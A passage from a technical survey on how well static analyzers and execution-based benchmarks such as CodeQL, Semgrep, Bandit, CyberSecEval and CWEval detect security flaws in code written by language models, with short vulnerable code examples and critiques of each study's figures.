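Like the earlier `find_user(cur, name)`, the contract function in the GitHub thread is a fragment with no source for a taint query to start from. It only builds and returns a string. The CodeQL maintainer wrote that, taken alone, the code is "completely safe" as far as CodeQL's analysis is concerned.

For some purposes, researchers have dropped the requirement for a source. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that CodeQL's preference for precision causes misses, and uses CodeQL mainly as a list of sinks. The list has thousands of entries, some generated by AI. The system collects every call to a sink, then discards calls that receive only constants and calls that the program can't reach. A language model examines the rest. This keeps calls like the one in `find_user`, but running the model on each remaining call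 costs money.

### A missing check

Some flaws involve no dangerous flow at all:

```python
@app.route("/delete")
def delete():
    cur.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (request.args["id"],))
    return "deleted"
```

The query is parameterized, so nobody can inject SQL. But the function never checks who is making the request, so anyone can delete any order by entering its number. A taint tool is right to report no injection here. The flaw is a missing permission check, which a tool can find only if someone has specified where such checks belong. A project could require one in every function that handles a web request, but that rule would need exceptions for public pages.

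*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) treats missing checks as the typical flaw in generated programs that work but fail a security test. Static analyzers raised a warning of the right type on 15% of those programs, only slightly more often than on secure ones (12%). On another set of tasks, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. Many of the weaknesses in that set have no code pattern for a rule to match.

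Neither result includes CodeQL, but its deeper analysis wouldn't help where there is no data-flow path to follow. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL covered only some of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous.

### Language models that fill in the lists

Li and colleagues built IRIS to deal with undescribed libraries. It works in four steps:

1. CodeQL lists the library functions that a Java project calls, and the parameters of the project's own public functions.
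2. A language model labels each one as a source, a sink or neither, for a given type of flaw.
3. CodeQL runs its taint analysis with those labels instead of its own lists.
4. The model reads the code around each reported path and discards those it considers false alarms.

For cron-utils, the model labelled the schedule text as a source and `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate` as a sink. CodeQL then reported eight paths, of which the model discarded five and kept the real flaw. IRIS can also find flaws in code that never reads from a network, because the second step can label a parameter as a source.

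The researchers tested IRIS on 120 known flaws, each from a different Java project. The projects averaged 300,000 lines of code.

| Type of flaw | Known flaws | Found by CodeQL | Found by IRIS with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 55 | 22 | 31 |
| Shell-command injection | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting (running code in another visitor's browser) | 31 | 4 | 13 |
| Code injection | 21 | 0 | 8 |
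| All | 120 | 27 | 55 |

IRIS found twice as many flaws as CodeQL with the same data-flow engine, so CodeQL clearly missed many flaws because of missing source and sink labels. Both kinds of label mattered. IRIS found 36 flaws with the model's sources and CodeQL's sinks, but only 24 with CodeQL's sources and the model's sinks, which is fewer than CodeQL found alone.

On average, 85% of the paths that IRIS reported in a project were still false alarms by the researchers' measure, against 90% for CodeQL. The measure counts a path as false unless it goes through code that the developers later fixed, so it may count other real flaws as false alarms. When the researchers checked 50 IRIS reports by hand, 27 looked potentially exploitable. IRIS had a higher rate of false alarms than CodeQL with each of the six other language models they tried. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer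 ones would probably label functions more accurately.

IRIS still missed 65 of the 120 flaws. It can't follow a value through a file any better than CodeQL can, and it doesn't try to identify sanitizers, because *IRIS* assumes these rarely vary for the four types of flaw. The model might notice an inadequate check when it reviews a path, but only if CodeQL has reported that path. IRIS gained support for seven more types of weakness in July 2025. *QLCoder* (2025) ran IRIS and found that some of its queries contained so many sources and sinks that they ran out of memory.

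QLCoder has the model write a complete CodeQL query to detect a known flaw. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that QLCoder succeeded on 53.4% of an enlarged version of the IRIS benchmark, and that results got worse when the model could compile and run queries without restriction. QLCoder succeeded on both SQL injections and 12 of 20 code injections, but on only one of six flaws in authorization and access control. Six is a small sample, but the low score is what one would expect if most of those flaws consisted of missing checks.

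### Queries that must be literal

Srinivasan and Bleaney, in *PEP 675*, a proposal for the Python language, take the opposite approach to taint analysis. They suggest that a query function should accept only text that the programmer typed. The library's author declares this once:

```python
def execute(self, sql: LiteralString, parameters=...): ...
```

A type checker, which many Python programmers already run to catch mismatched values, then enforces it. Joining two strings gives a `LiteralString` only if both are literal. In program 3, `q` therefore stops being a `LiteralString` at `q += name`, and the checker rejects `cur.execute(q)`. It rejects programs 1 and 2 for the same reason and accepts programs 5 and 6. It would also accept the harmless version of program 3 in which `name` is `"Alice"`.

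Requiring a string literal inside the call would annoy many more people. In a sample of open-source projects that use `sqlite3`, Srinivasan and Bleaney found that about 33% of the calls to `execute` passed a variable, and some of those variables held queries that the programmer had built safely. `LiteralString` allows these queries, including those built in a helper function, where Semgrep's constant propagation fails.

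The type check needs no list of sources, so it avoids several of the problems above. It rejects the query in `find_user` if `name` has the ordinary string type, regardless of what calls the function. It also rejects the query on the order page if the database library declares the names it returns as ordinary strings. Escaping doesn't turn an ordinary string into a literal one, so the checker rejects a query built from an escaped string whether or not the sanitizer is adequate.

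The programmer has to use placeholders for values. Table names must come from strings in the code, so a program that reads them from a settings file fails the check even if the file is trustworthy. The method also doesn't suit functions that must accept outside text, such as one that opens a file the visitor has chosen. The `delete` function passes because its query is a literal.

Program 4 may get through as well. `by_name` has no type annotations, so some checkers give its result the type `Any`, which they accept everywhere. Srinivasan and Bleaney list this among the limits of `LiteralString`, and add that some programmers don't run a type checker. A programmer can also silence the error with a `# type: ignore` comment, or convert an ordinary string into a `LiteralString` one letter at a time. Srinivasan and Bleaney say the type protects against careless developers but can't stop malicious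 ones.

It also doesn't help with a library that hasn't adopted it. *Accepting PEP 675*, the Python Steering Council's approval message, predicts that tightening widely used functions will be a challenge because so much existing code passes them ordinary strings.

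## Generated code graded by people

To calculate a scanner's recall on generated code, someone has to read the code and decide which samples are flawed. Many researchers skip this step and use a scanner's results instead. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed nine studies of secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analyzers, and four of those involved no manual inspection. In another, a sample counted as vulnerable if Bandit, CodeQL or a human reviewer flagged it, so every false alarm was counted as a flaw.

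### 1,080 answers from GPT-4o

For their own comparison, Firouzi and Ghafari took 1,080 Python samples from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o answered 108 tasks ten times each, criticizing and revising its drafts. Each task targets one weakness from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. One reviewer checked every sample for its target weakness, and a second independently checked one sample per task. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. By the reviewers' labels, about 420 of the samples (39%) were vulnerable.

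The precision and recall in this table are the published figures. The counts follow from them, to the nearest five.

| | Precision | Recall | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 0.52 | 0.54 | 225 | 210 |
| CodeQL | 0.67 | 0.34 | 145 | 70 |
| Samples that both flagged | 0.76 | 0.30 | 125 | 40 |

CodeQL found only about 20 flaws that Semgrep missed, while Semgrep found about 100 that CodeQL missed. Both tools missed about 175. A team that ran both and acted on every report would have caught 58% of the flaws, but about half of the reports would have been wrong.

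Semgrep passed 60% of the samples as secure and the reviewers passed 61%, but they often disagreed about individual samples. The totals are close because Semgrep's 195 or so misses and 210 false alarms nearly cancel out. Its estimate of how often GPT-4o writes vulnerable code was therefore right by luck, and could be wrong for the next model.

The paper reports that 65% of Semgrep's results and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human labels. These percentages don't fit the precision and recall it reports. Semgrep correctly flagged 225 samples and correctly passed 450, for a total of 675 out of 1,080, or about 63%. The same calculation for CodeQL gives about 68%, which puts it ahead of Semgrep rather than behind. Neither figure is impressive, since a tool that called every sample secure would agree with the reviewers 61% of the time.

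The precision figures call for some caution. The reviewers looked only for each task's target weakness, so a "secure" sample may contain a different flaw. Both tools often reported other weaknesses, and nobody checked those reports. If a scanner correctly reported one in a "secure" sample, that may have counted as a false positive. The ten answers to each task are also probably similar, so the 1,080 samples carry less information than 1,080 unrelated programs would.

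Both tools missed a flaw in code that redirects a website's visitors to another address. GPT-4o's code checks the address with a regular expression meant to allow only `example.com`, but `https://example.com@evil.com` may still pass. A browser treats `example.com` in that address as a user name and goes to `evil.com`. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, but it identified the problem once the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects. The `startswith` check on file paths has the same kind of flaw.

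### DeVAIC and its 500 snippets

Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024) used broader labels in an earlier study, *DeVAIC*. They gave 125 prompts to each of four assistants (Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5). Three people independently checked each of the 500 snippets for any weakness. The reviewers disagreed on about 2% of cases, settled those by discussion, and judged 271 snippets (54%) vulnerable.

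| Tool | Method | Precision | Recall | Time for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVAIC | regular expressions | 0.97 | 0.92 | about 80 seconds |
| Bandit | syntax-tree rules | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.7 seconds |
| Semgrep | patterns | 0.91 | 0.58 | 2 minutes |
| CodeQL | data-flow and other queries | 0.85 | 0.39 | 9.5 minutes |
| PyT | taint analysis | 0.96 | 0.09 | 4 minutes |

The recall figures for Semgrep and CodeQL are close to those from the GPT-4o samples (0.54 and 0.34), but this isn't fully independent confirmation because both studies drew on the LLMSecEval and SecurityEval prompt collections. Precision differs far more. Semgrep's was 0.91 in this study and 0.52 in the GPT-4o study, probably in large part because a report in this study could be correct about any weakness, while the GPT-4o study's labels covered only one per sample.

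DeVAIC is meant to handle "incomplete" code, which in practice means snippets that call a library without importing it, as 65 of the 500 did. Python snippets like these can still be parsed, because `yaml.load(payload)` is valid syntax with or without `import yaml` above it. Cotroneo and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they write that tools such as Bandit and CodeQL can't build a syntax tree for them. Without the import, though, the scanner has no record of what `yaml` refers to, which some rules need.

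Incomplete code explains little of DeVAIC's lead in the table, because the researchers added the missing imports before running the other tools. The choice of rules explains more. The researchers derived the 85 rules from 240 vulnerable snippets, some from SecurityEval, which also supplied some of the test prompts. DeVAIC was therefore tuned to problems like those in the test, and its recall on other code may well be lower.

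One of the rules imitates taint analysis with text searches:

1. Put the whole snippet on one line.
2. Search for `request.args.get(`.
3. Extract the name of the variable that receives the result.
4. Search for that variable as the argument of another call, and report the snippet if there is one.

This connects a source with a later call without a tree or a control-flow graph. But as described, step 4 accepts any function, so the rule would report `len(name)`. It would also lose track of the visitor's text in program 3, where the value goes into `q` and only `q` reaches the call. When the researchers joined snippets into longer and longer programs, the regular expressions' running time grew roughly with the square of the program's length, reaching 75 seconds for about 6,900 tokens (words and symbols).

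### Why the data-flow tools found fewer flaws

CodeQL had lower recall than Semgrep in both studies, and PyT, which does only taint analysis, found 9% of the vulnerable snippets, although following values should in theory reveal more flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari don't explain CodeQL's lower recall, so the explanations below are inferences from how the tools work.

The likeliest is that short fragments often lack a source that the tool recognizes. One of the DeVAIC prompts asks for code that gets the user's input from the request and evaluates it. A model answered with this:

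```python
user_input = input("Please enter your input: ")
evaluated_input = eval(user_input)
print(evaluated_input)
```

The human graders counted this as eval injection, and Bandit reports any call to `eval`. A taint tool reports it only if `input()` is on its list of sources, and a list written for web applications may contain only web requests. PyT, for example, gets its sources from frameworks such as Flask and Django. An answer that took `user_input` as a function parameter would have no source, like the earlier `find_user`.

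Coverage could also explain part of the gap. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found that CodeQL covers only some of MITRE's top 25 weaknesses, and all 1,080 GPT-4o samples target weaknesses on that list. A tool with no query for a weakness misses every instance of it, however good its data-flow engine is.

Many of the flaws also involve no flow of untrusted data. The graders of the DeVAIC snippets assigned 404 weakness labels, including 33 for hard-coded credentials, 20 for weak cryptography and 19 for wrong file permissions. A rule that recognizes a particular call or argument is enough to catch many of these, so data-flow analysis adds little.

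CodeQL appeared to trade recall for precision on the GPT-4o samples, where its precision was 0.67 against Semgrep's 0.52, but not on the DeVAIC snippets, where its precision was about the same as Bandit's and lower than Semgrep's.

The results for individual assistants suggest, but don't establish, that missing sources explain CodeQL's low recall. CodeQL found 54% of the vulnerable ChatGPT snippets and 26% of those from GitHub Copilot. GitHub Copilot left out imports in 31% of its snippets, against 5% for ChatGPT, so it may have written fragments where ChatGPT wrote whole programs. But 53% of ChatGPT's vulnerable snippets had more than one weakness, compared with 12% of GitHub Copilot's, so every tool had more chances to find something in ChatGPT's code. Connecting each fragment to a small web application and scanning it again would test the explanation. If recall rose sharply, missing sources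 would be the main cause.

### CyberSecEval's detector

Much of the older work on generated code rests on a scanner that people had checked only on a small sample. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, presented Meta's benchmark for the security of code-writing models. Its Insecure Code Detector has 189 rules for 50 weakness types in eight languages. Some are Semgrep patterns, some are regular expressions, and some use weggli, a search tool for C and C++. The detector can handle code that doesn't parse. (Meta's later tool CodeShield applies the same idea to code in daily use.)

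To validate the detector, the researchers labelled 400 model answers by hand, 50 per language. It had 96% precision and 79% recall, much better than Semgrep or CodeQL did on the GPT-4o samples. The detector's design partly explains the difference.

The detector looks for insecure practices, not for flaws that an attacker could exploit. For example, using `rand()` to shuffle a playlist in a C program is an insecure practice because `rand()` is predictable, but an attacker can't exploit it. If the labels use the same definition, flagging that call is correct. High precision is much easier to reach when the detector only has to find risky calls than when it has to determine whether they are exploitable.

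Meta's researchers also used the same detector to choose the test cases. They ran it on open-source code and turned each hit into a prompt. For one set of tests, they gave the model the ten lines before the hit and asked it to continue. For the other, they had a language model turn the code into a written instruction. Every test therefore starts from a flaw that the detector can find. If the detector misses queries built like program 3, no test starts from such a query, so its 79% recall, measured on these tests, hardly reflects those misses.

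Even those figures would raise the headline result. The detector flagged 30% of the models' answers on average. If 96% of the flagged answers were insecure, and those made up 79% of all insecure answers, then about 36% of the models' answers were insecure.

Some of what CyberSecEval counted as a tendency to write insecure code came from models following the prompt. *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, found that 23.5% of the benchmark's written instructions explicitly mention an insecure practice. One asks for a C function that fills an array with random numbers "using the standard library functions rand() and malloc()". A model that follows this instruction fails the test because the detector flags `rand()`. Removing such prompts raised the models' scores by between 8.3% and 13.1%. In the tests that ask a model to continue a file, comments often pointed towards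 the insecure practice, and removing them raised scores by between 12.2% and 22.2%.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), who built the competing benchmark CWEval, criticize CyberSecEval's specifications as unclear and impractical. They call for benchmarks that assess both whether code works and whether it is secure. The detector can't do this alone, since an answer with no working code can pass by matching no rule. Bhatt and colleagues therefore reported a separate quality score, but it compares the answer's text with the original code and doesn't involve running the answer.

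Researchers have continued to use the detector. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) relies on it alone and treats any snippet that matches no rule as secure. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) still calls CyberSecEval widely adopted. The benchmark has no tests of whether the code works, so the paper uses a language model to judge that.

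### When Bandit raises every flag

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, wanted to know whether mentioning an industry in the prompt, such as nuclear power or banking, changes the security of the code. They gave nine Python tasks to seven models in many versions, got 4,152 answers that contained code, and ran Bandit and Semgrep on all of them. They found no significant effect of industry. Their counts by tool are more useful here:

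| Task | Flagged | Bandit only | Both tools | Semgrep only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading saved data | 410 | 95 | 315 | 0 |
| Running shell commands | 65 | 17 | 48 | 0 |
| Opening files | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The other six tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 515 | 152 | 363 | 0 |

Bandit raised all 515 flags, and Semgrep added none. Four fifths of the flags came from a single task, so this result doesn't show that Semgrep is redundant in general. In that task, the models usually loaded saved data with `pickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in the file it reads. Bandit has rules for both importing and calling `pickle`, so it was almost certain to flag this code. On the DeVAIC snippets, where the flaws were more varied, Semgrep and Bandit had similar recall.

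The 40 flags on the file task deserve some doubt. The researchers count Bandit's rule B108 as a detector of path traversal, in which a visitor escapes from a directory, but B108 flags fixed temporary directories such as `/tmp`. It can therefore flag programs that don't allow path traversal and miss programs that do. The researchers did check 50 findings by hand, and they judged 92% of them correct.

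The six tasks with no flags were a better test of the tools. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran each read 90 programs from these tasks, 15 per task, and agreed on 75 before discussing the rest. They concluded that 24 of the 90 were vulnerable. Fourteen of those were among the 15 programs that display a user profile as a web page, and they let a visitor insert a script that runs in other people's browsers. Of the other ten, seven used weak cryptography, two generated weak random values, and one was open to SQL injection.

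If the same proportion holds for all the programs from those six tasks, about 740 of them are vulnerable, more than the 515 that the tools flagged. Bandit and Semgrep would then have a combined recall of about 40% at best. This projection is rough because it rests on 90 programs and the two readers' kappa was only 0.62. However, checking only the flagged programs would have shown a precision of 92% and given no estimate of recall.

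### Dangerous functions in C

A scanner that reports every call to a dangerous function measures how often programmers use that function, not how often they misuse it. Lee, Ju and colleagues at Korea University measured the two separately in *Human vs AI* (2026). They collected 113 questions about C from the programming forum Stack Overflow and compared the accepted human answers with code from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the questions were newer than the models' training data, and each model answered each question three times.

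Their list of dangerous functions includes `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits, and `system`, which runs a shell command. They counted the calls to these functions, then used three static analyzers (Cppcheck, Flawfinder and Semgrep) to decide which calls were unsafe.

| Author | Dangerous functions per file | Per 100 lines | Share judged unsafe | Unsafe calls per 100 lines |
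|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow users | 0.50 | 1.9 | 54% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.71 | 3.1 | 34% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.39 | 2.5 | 42% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.92 | 2.7 | 44% | 1.2 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The models used dangerous functions more often than people did but misused a smaller share of them, and the two differences roughly cancel out. (According to one sentence in the paper, people used these functions more often, but this contradicts the paper's own counts and abstract.) A tool that only looked for the names would rank GPT-5 last, with more than 1.5 times as many hits per line as the human answers, although all four have similar numbers of unsafe calls per line.

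No person checked whether the "unsafe" calls were flaws, so the comparison depends on the analyzers' accuracy. The human figure is also uncertain because the 113 answers contained only 57 such calls.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 how each function can go wrong and asked it to revise its code. The number of files with an unsafe `strcpy` fell from nine to two, but for `read` it fell only from 13 to 12. They explain that functions like `strcpy` have an obvious safer replacement, while using `read` safely takes more thought. The scanners' dependence on names may add to the difference, because replacing `strcpy` with `strncpy_s` removes the name that a rule looks for, while a program with a correct length check around `read` still contains `read`.

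### Multi-step construction in the graded samples

Human labels can show how many flaws a tool misses, and in which weakness types. To show that the tool misses flaws because programs build a value in several steps, researchers would also have to record how each program built the value. These studies instead sort their results by weakness type, language or model, and programs 1, 2, 3 and 4 would all have the same label, "SQL injection".

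Surprisingly, only three of the 404 labels on the DeVAIC snippets are for SQL injection, and DeVAIC's 35 weakness types don't include it. Program 3 may be a common pattern in generated code, but three cases are too few to show how it affects a scanner's recall.

The SecDrift task for SQL comes closest to a test. It asks for a function that searches a table by name, status and value, and copes with any of these being absent. The natural solution is to start with a fixed query and add a condition for each filter in use:

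```python
q = "SELECT * FROM records WHERE 1=1"
params = []
if status is not None:
    q += " AND status = ?"
    params.append(status)
cur.execute(q, params)
```

This multi-step construction is safe because the program adds only fixed text and passes the value separately. B608 correctly reports nothing here, but it would also report nothing if the third-last line were `q += " AND status = '" + status + "'"`. Of the 15 programs that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read for this task, 11 were secure, three never reached a database query, and one had a flaw that both tools missed. The paper doesn't classify the 15 by how they built the query, but its code and verdicts are public, so readers could classify them.

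A more direct experiment would take generated programs that people have judged vulnerable, rewrite each in the forms of programs 1 to 4, and scan every version. The flaw would stay the same across versions, so any drop in recall between forms would be due to the construction.

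## Generated code that is run after scanning

Running code can settle whether a flaw is real. For example, entering `' OR TRUE; --` as the name in program 1 returns every user's row. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for this kind of evidence in Python files that had already passed a scan. They triggered a flaw in about one in eight of these files, but most of the files came from collections of deliberately risky code, and few of the flaws were injection.

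### From 1,355 files to 83

The experiment had three stages:

1. Bandit and Semgrep scanned 1,355 files. A single report from either tool, at any severity or confidence, was enough to remove a file. The tools flagged 701 files and left 654.
2. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, read each clean file and proposed weaknesses, checking each against MITRE's definition. It read every file five times, and the researchers kept a proposal only if it came up at least three times. This gave 394 proposed weaknesses in 235 files.
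3. The same model wrote an attack for each proposal and ran it in a Docker container, an isolated environment, with no network access and 256 MB of memory. It again made five attempts, and a weakness counted as confirmed if at least three succeeded.

| Verdict | Proposed weaknesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 30.5% |
| Partly confirmed | 20 | 5.1% |
| Not triggered | 208 | 52.8% |
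| Inconclusive | 46 | 11.7% |

The 120 confirmed weaknesses were in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654. Adding the partly confirmed ones raises this to 95 files (14.5%).

A clean scan from these two tools is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe. The model proposed nothing for the other 419 clean files, so nobody ran them, and some may be flawed too. Nobody ran the 701 flagged files either, so it's hard to say how much a clean scan lowers the risk. If attacks had succeeded on half of the flagged files, a clean file would carry about a quarter of the risk of a flagged one. At 13%, the scan would give a developer almost no information.

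### Which files, and which flaws

| Collection | Files scanned | Proposed weaknesses | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 810 | 315 | 106 (34%) |
| CyberNative | 424 | 42 | 12 (29%) |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 37 | 2 (5%) |

*RedCode* (2024), which tests whether AI agents will run dangerous code, supplied 88% of the confirmed cases. Its developers wrote risky snippets by hand and then used AI to produce more, so it is unsurprising that many do something dangerous. CyberNative consists of vulnerable code written by a language model. SecurityEval, whose tasks were selected by hand, comes closest to ordinary programming, and only two of its 37 proposed weaknesses were confirmed.

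Pourleyli and colleagues call their rate both a lower bound and an "upper-leaning estimate". Both descriptions make sense. The 654 files probably contain more flaws than the attacks revealed. But the study didn't include code that an assistant writes for a developer, and the rate is probably too high for that kind of code.

Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker makes the program use too much memory or processor time, was the most common type, with 27 confirmed cases. The container's small memory limit may have raised this count, since a program that needs 300 MB fails there but runs normally on most servers.

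Weak random numbers came next, with 15 cases under CWE-338 and 14 under CWE-330. The model confirmed every one it had proposed. According to Pourleyli and colleagues, confirming such a weakness often just means showing that the program's random number generator isn't designed for security. A reader can see that from the function's name, so running the program adds little. The same model proposed and verified each weakness, so it could repeat its own mistakes, and taking a majority of five attempts doesn't prevent that.

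The CWE numbering makes the gap in the scanners' coverage look larger than it is. The researchers list CWE-338 among the types that neither scanner reported in any file, but CWE-338 is a narrower category within CWE-330, which Bandit reported elsewhere in the collection. A single call could also count as two confirmed weaknesses, one under each number.

The model proposed many code injections (CWE-94) and confirmed none. One likely reason is that Bandit reports every call to `eval`, so files with the most obvious code injection never got past the first stage. The paper gives counts for eight weakness types, which account for 90 of the 120 confirmed cases. Neither SQL injection nor shell-command injection is among the eight, so together they account for at most 30 cases.

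The result therefore provides little evidence about values that a program assembles before a call. Thirteen confirmed cases involve file paths that an outsider can influence, and some of those programs may build the path in stages, as program 3 builds its query. But the researchers didn't record how each program built its values. They also didn't run CodeQL, so the experiment can't show whether deeper data-flow analysis would have caught the flaws.

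### What scanning and running cost

Scanning all 1,355 files took 77 seconds. The two later stages took about 29 hours of processing and 96 million tokens:

| Stage | Files | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit and Semgrep | 1,355 | 77 seconds | none |
| Proposing weaknesses | 654 | 10.5 hours | 24.6 million |
| Writing and running attacks | 235 | 18.2 hours | 71.7 million |

The scanners took 0.06 seconds per file, and the rest took 158 seconds per clean file, nearly 2,800 times as long. Each file with a confirmed flaw took about 21 minutes and 1.2 million tokens. Making one attempt instead of five would cut the time and tokens by roughly four fifths, but the verdicts would be less stable. A team could also run many attacks at once. Half of the attempts took 25 seconds or less, while the slowest took more than 20 minutes.

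Most of this effort goes into inventing a new attack for each program. A benchmark can require less effort per program, because one attack works for every answer to the same task.

### CWEval

Peng and colleagues built the CWEval benchmark to check the security of generated code with tests instead of a scanner. They had found scanners unreliable for this purpose. For example, only 562 of 1,916 vulnerable samples in CyberSecEval still triggered the scanner that had originally flagged them.

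They also show that one CodeQL rule gives wrong results for a function that decides whether to redirect a visitor to a given web address. The rule looks for unsafe checks that use `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. It caught two insecure versions of the function, missed two others that were only slightly different, and flagged a secure one. A test can instead pass the function a hostile address and check where the visitor would be sent.

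Other tests in CWEval measure how long a program takes, look for illegal memory access, or check whether an attack has changed stored data. Each task has a secure reference solution that passes every test, and an insecure one that works but fails a security test. Together, the two solutions confirm that the flaw is real and that a programmer can avoid it while keeping the code working.

The way a program builds its query doesn't affect such a test. A test that checks whether a program returns other people's rows would fail programs 1 to 4 and pass program 6. Program 5 needs a different test because it returns every row by design.

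The benchmark has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 weakness types. It reports two scores. The first, func@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers from a model works. The second, func-sec@k, is the chance that at least one both works and passes the security tests. If *c* of a model's *n* answers to a task pass, the score for that task is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If two answers out of 100 pass, the score is 2% for *k* = 1 and about 75% for *k* = 50. Scores for large *k* show whether a model can ever write a secure answer, while the score for *k* = 1 is closer to what a developer gets by accepting the first answer.

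In the original results, 81% of GPT-4o's first answers worked, and 50% both worked and were secure. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78% and 47%.

The benchmark also gave a different result for SafeCoder, a training method meant to make models write safer code. SafeCoder's developers had measured security and functionality on separate tasks and found large gains in security with no loss of function. On CWEval, the training reduced the share of a model's answers that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 14% to 7%. About half of the working answers were insecure both before and after the training. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code.

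### CWEval on current models

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on CWEval, with 100 answers per task. They focus on the gap between the two scores, which at *k* = 1 is the share of all answers that work but are insecure. Among the newest main models, the gap ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

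The gap can understate progress. The insecure share of working answers fell from about 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to 30% for its successor. The gap changed little from the older model's 31 points because the share of all answers that worked rose from 69% to 94%.

Nearly all the models failed on log injection, in which an attacker uses a line break to forge an entry in a program's log. The Python answers typically write the visitor's message into the log unchanged:

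```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

A syntax-tree rule for log injection would have to report nearly every log message that contains a variable, including the harmless ones.

The results for `eval` depend on the language. Python answers usually parse an expression into a syntax tree and evaluate that. JavaScript has no expression parser in its standard library, and most JavaScript answers use `eval` or a similar function. Newer models don't always do better. Code open to eval injection had become rare in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but it was more common again in Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

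The task itself contributes to some failures, as it did in CyberSecEval. One Python task involves YAML, a format for settings files. Its prompt imports a loader that can run code hidden in the file. About 80% of the working answers for this type of weakness were insecure, mostly because the model used the imported loader. Every answer that called the safe loader passed. In JavaScript, where the YAML loader is safe by default, no working answer was insecure.

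CWEval is older than most of these models, so its tasks may have been in their training data, which would make the newer models look safer than they are. Several weakness types also have only one or two tasks, so a change in the results for one of these types may be due more to the task than to the model.

### SECODEPLT and a test that times out

*SECODEPLT* (2024) covers more weakness types than CWEval. Its current version has more than 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, covering 44 types. *SECODEPLT* started with about 1,600 human-checked samples and used a language model to reword the tasks and rename variables. It kept a new sample only if the vulnerable solution worked but failed the security tests, and the repaired solution passed all the tests.

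One task asks for a function that takes a string such as `some_text(other_text)` and returns the text outside and inside the parentheses. The two reference solutions differ only in their regular expression:

```python
r'(.+?)\((.*)\)'        # vulnerable
r'([^()]+?)\((.*)\)'    # repaired
```

Both expressions give the right answer on ordinary input. The security test supplies a string with one closing parenthesis followed by 165,100 opening ones. The vulnerable expression allows parentheses in the first part, so at each opening parenthesis Python searches the rest of the string for a closing one that isn't there. This takes about 14 billion steps, and the test times out. The repaired expression allows no parentheses in the first part, so the search ends at the first parenthesis.

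SECODEPLT uses rules instead of running code to detect weaknesses that a rule can recognize, such as weak random numbers. This seems more sensible than writing an attack to show which random number generator a program uses.

The benchmark puts its security advice in an optional reminder so that researchers can measure what a model does without it, but some task descriptions contain such advice too. For example, the description of a task that retrieves log files tells the model to make sure the file is inside the allowed directory.

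The researchers tried the Python tasks by hand on Cursor, a programming assistant. Its code passed 53% of the security tests without the reminder and 67% with it. The researchers also tested six models, the newest from early 2025. Even the best two failed to produce working code for more than half of the C and C++ tasks, so those results reflect the models' coding ability as much as the security of their code.

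### Stricter attacks on the same programs

BaxBench has a model write the whole server side of a web application, then attacks it over a network connection. Security experts wrote its tests by hand. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new tests for the same 28 applications, and accepted an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. Pourleyli and colleagues describe no such check on their attacks.

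More than twice as many of the same programs failed the new attacks as failed the experts' tests. In three applications, for example, the experts had tested only for path traversal, while GPT-5 also tried shell-command injection. Very few of the extra failures seem to be mistakes, since the researchers checked all 71 attacks by hand and found only one unsound. The new tests also missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' tests had caught, mainly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

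A pass rate is therefore an upper limit on how many programs are secure, and better tests can lower it a lot. For one type of flaw, resource exhaustion, the attacks themselves were often at fault, because many of them, in both sets, relied on large volumes of data that the specification didn't mention. Von Arx and colleagues left that type out of their main results, and it is also the type that Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed most often.

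Von Arx and colleagues used the same method to build a new benchmark of 40 applications. Each cost less than $4 and took about two hours to generate, plus 15 minutes of checking by a person, compared with about three hours to write one by hand. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 83% of the tasks, but only 36% of its programs both worked and resisted every attack.

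### Paths that no test reaches

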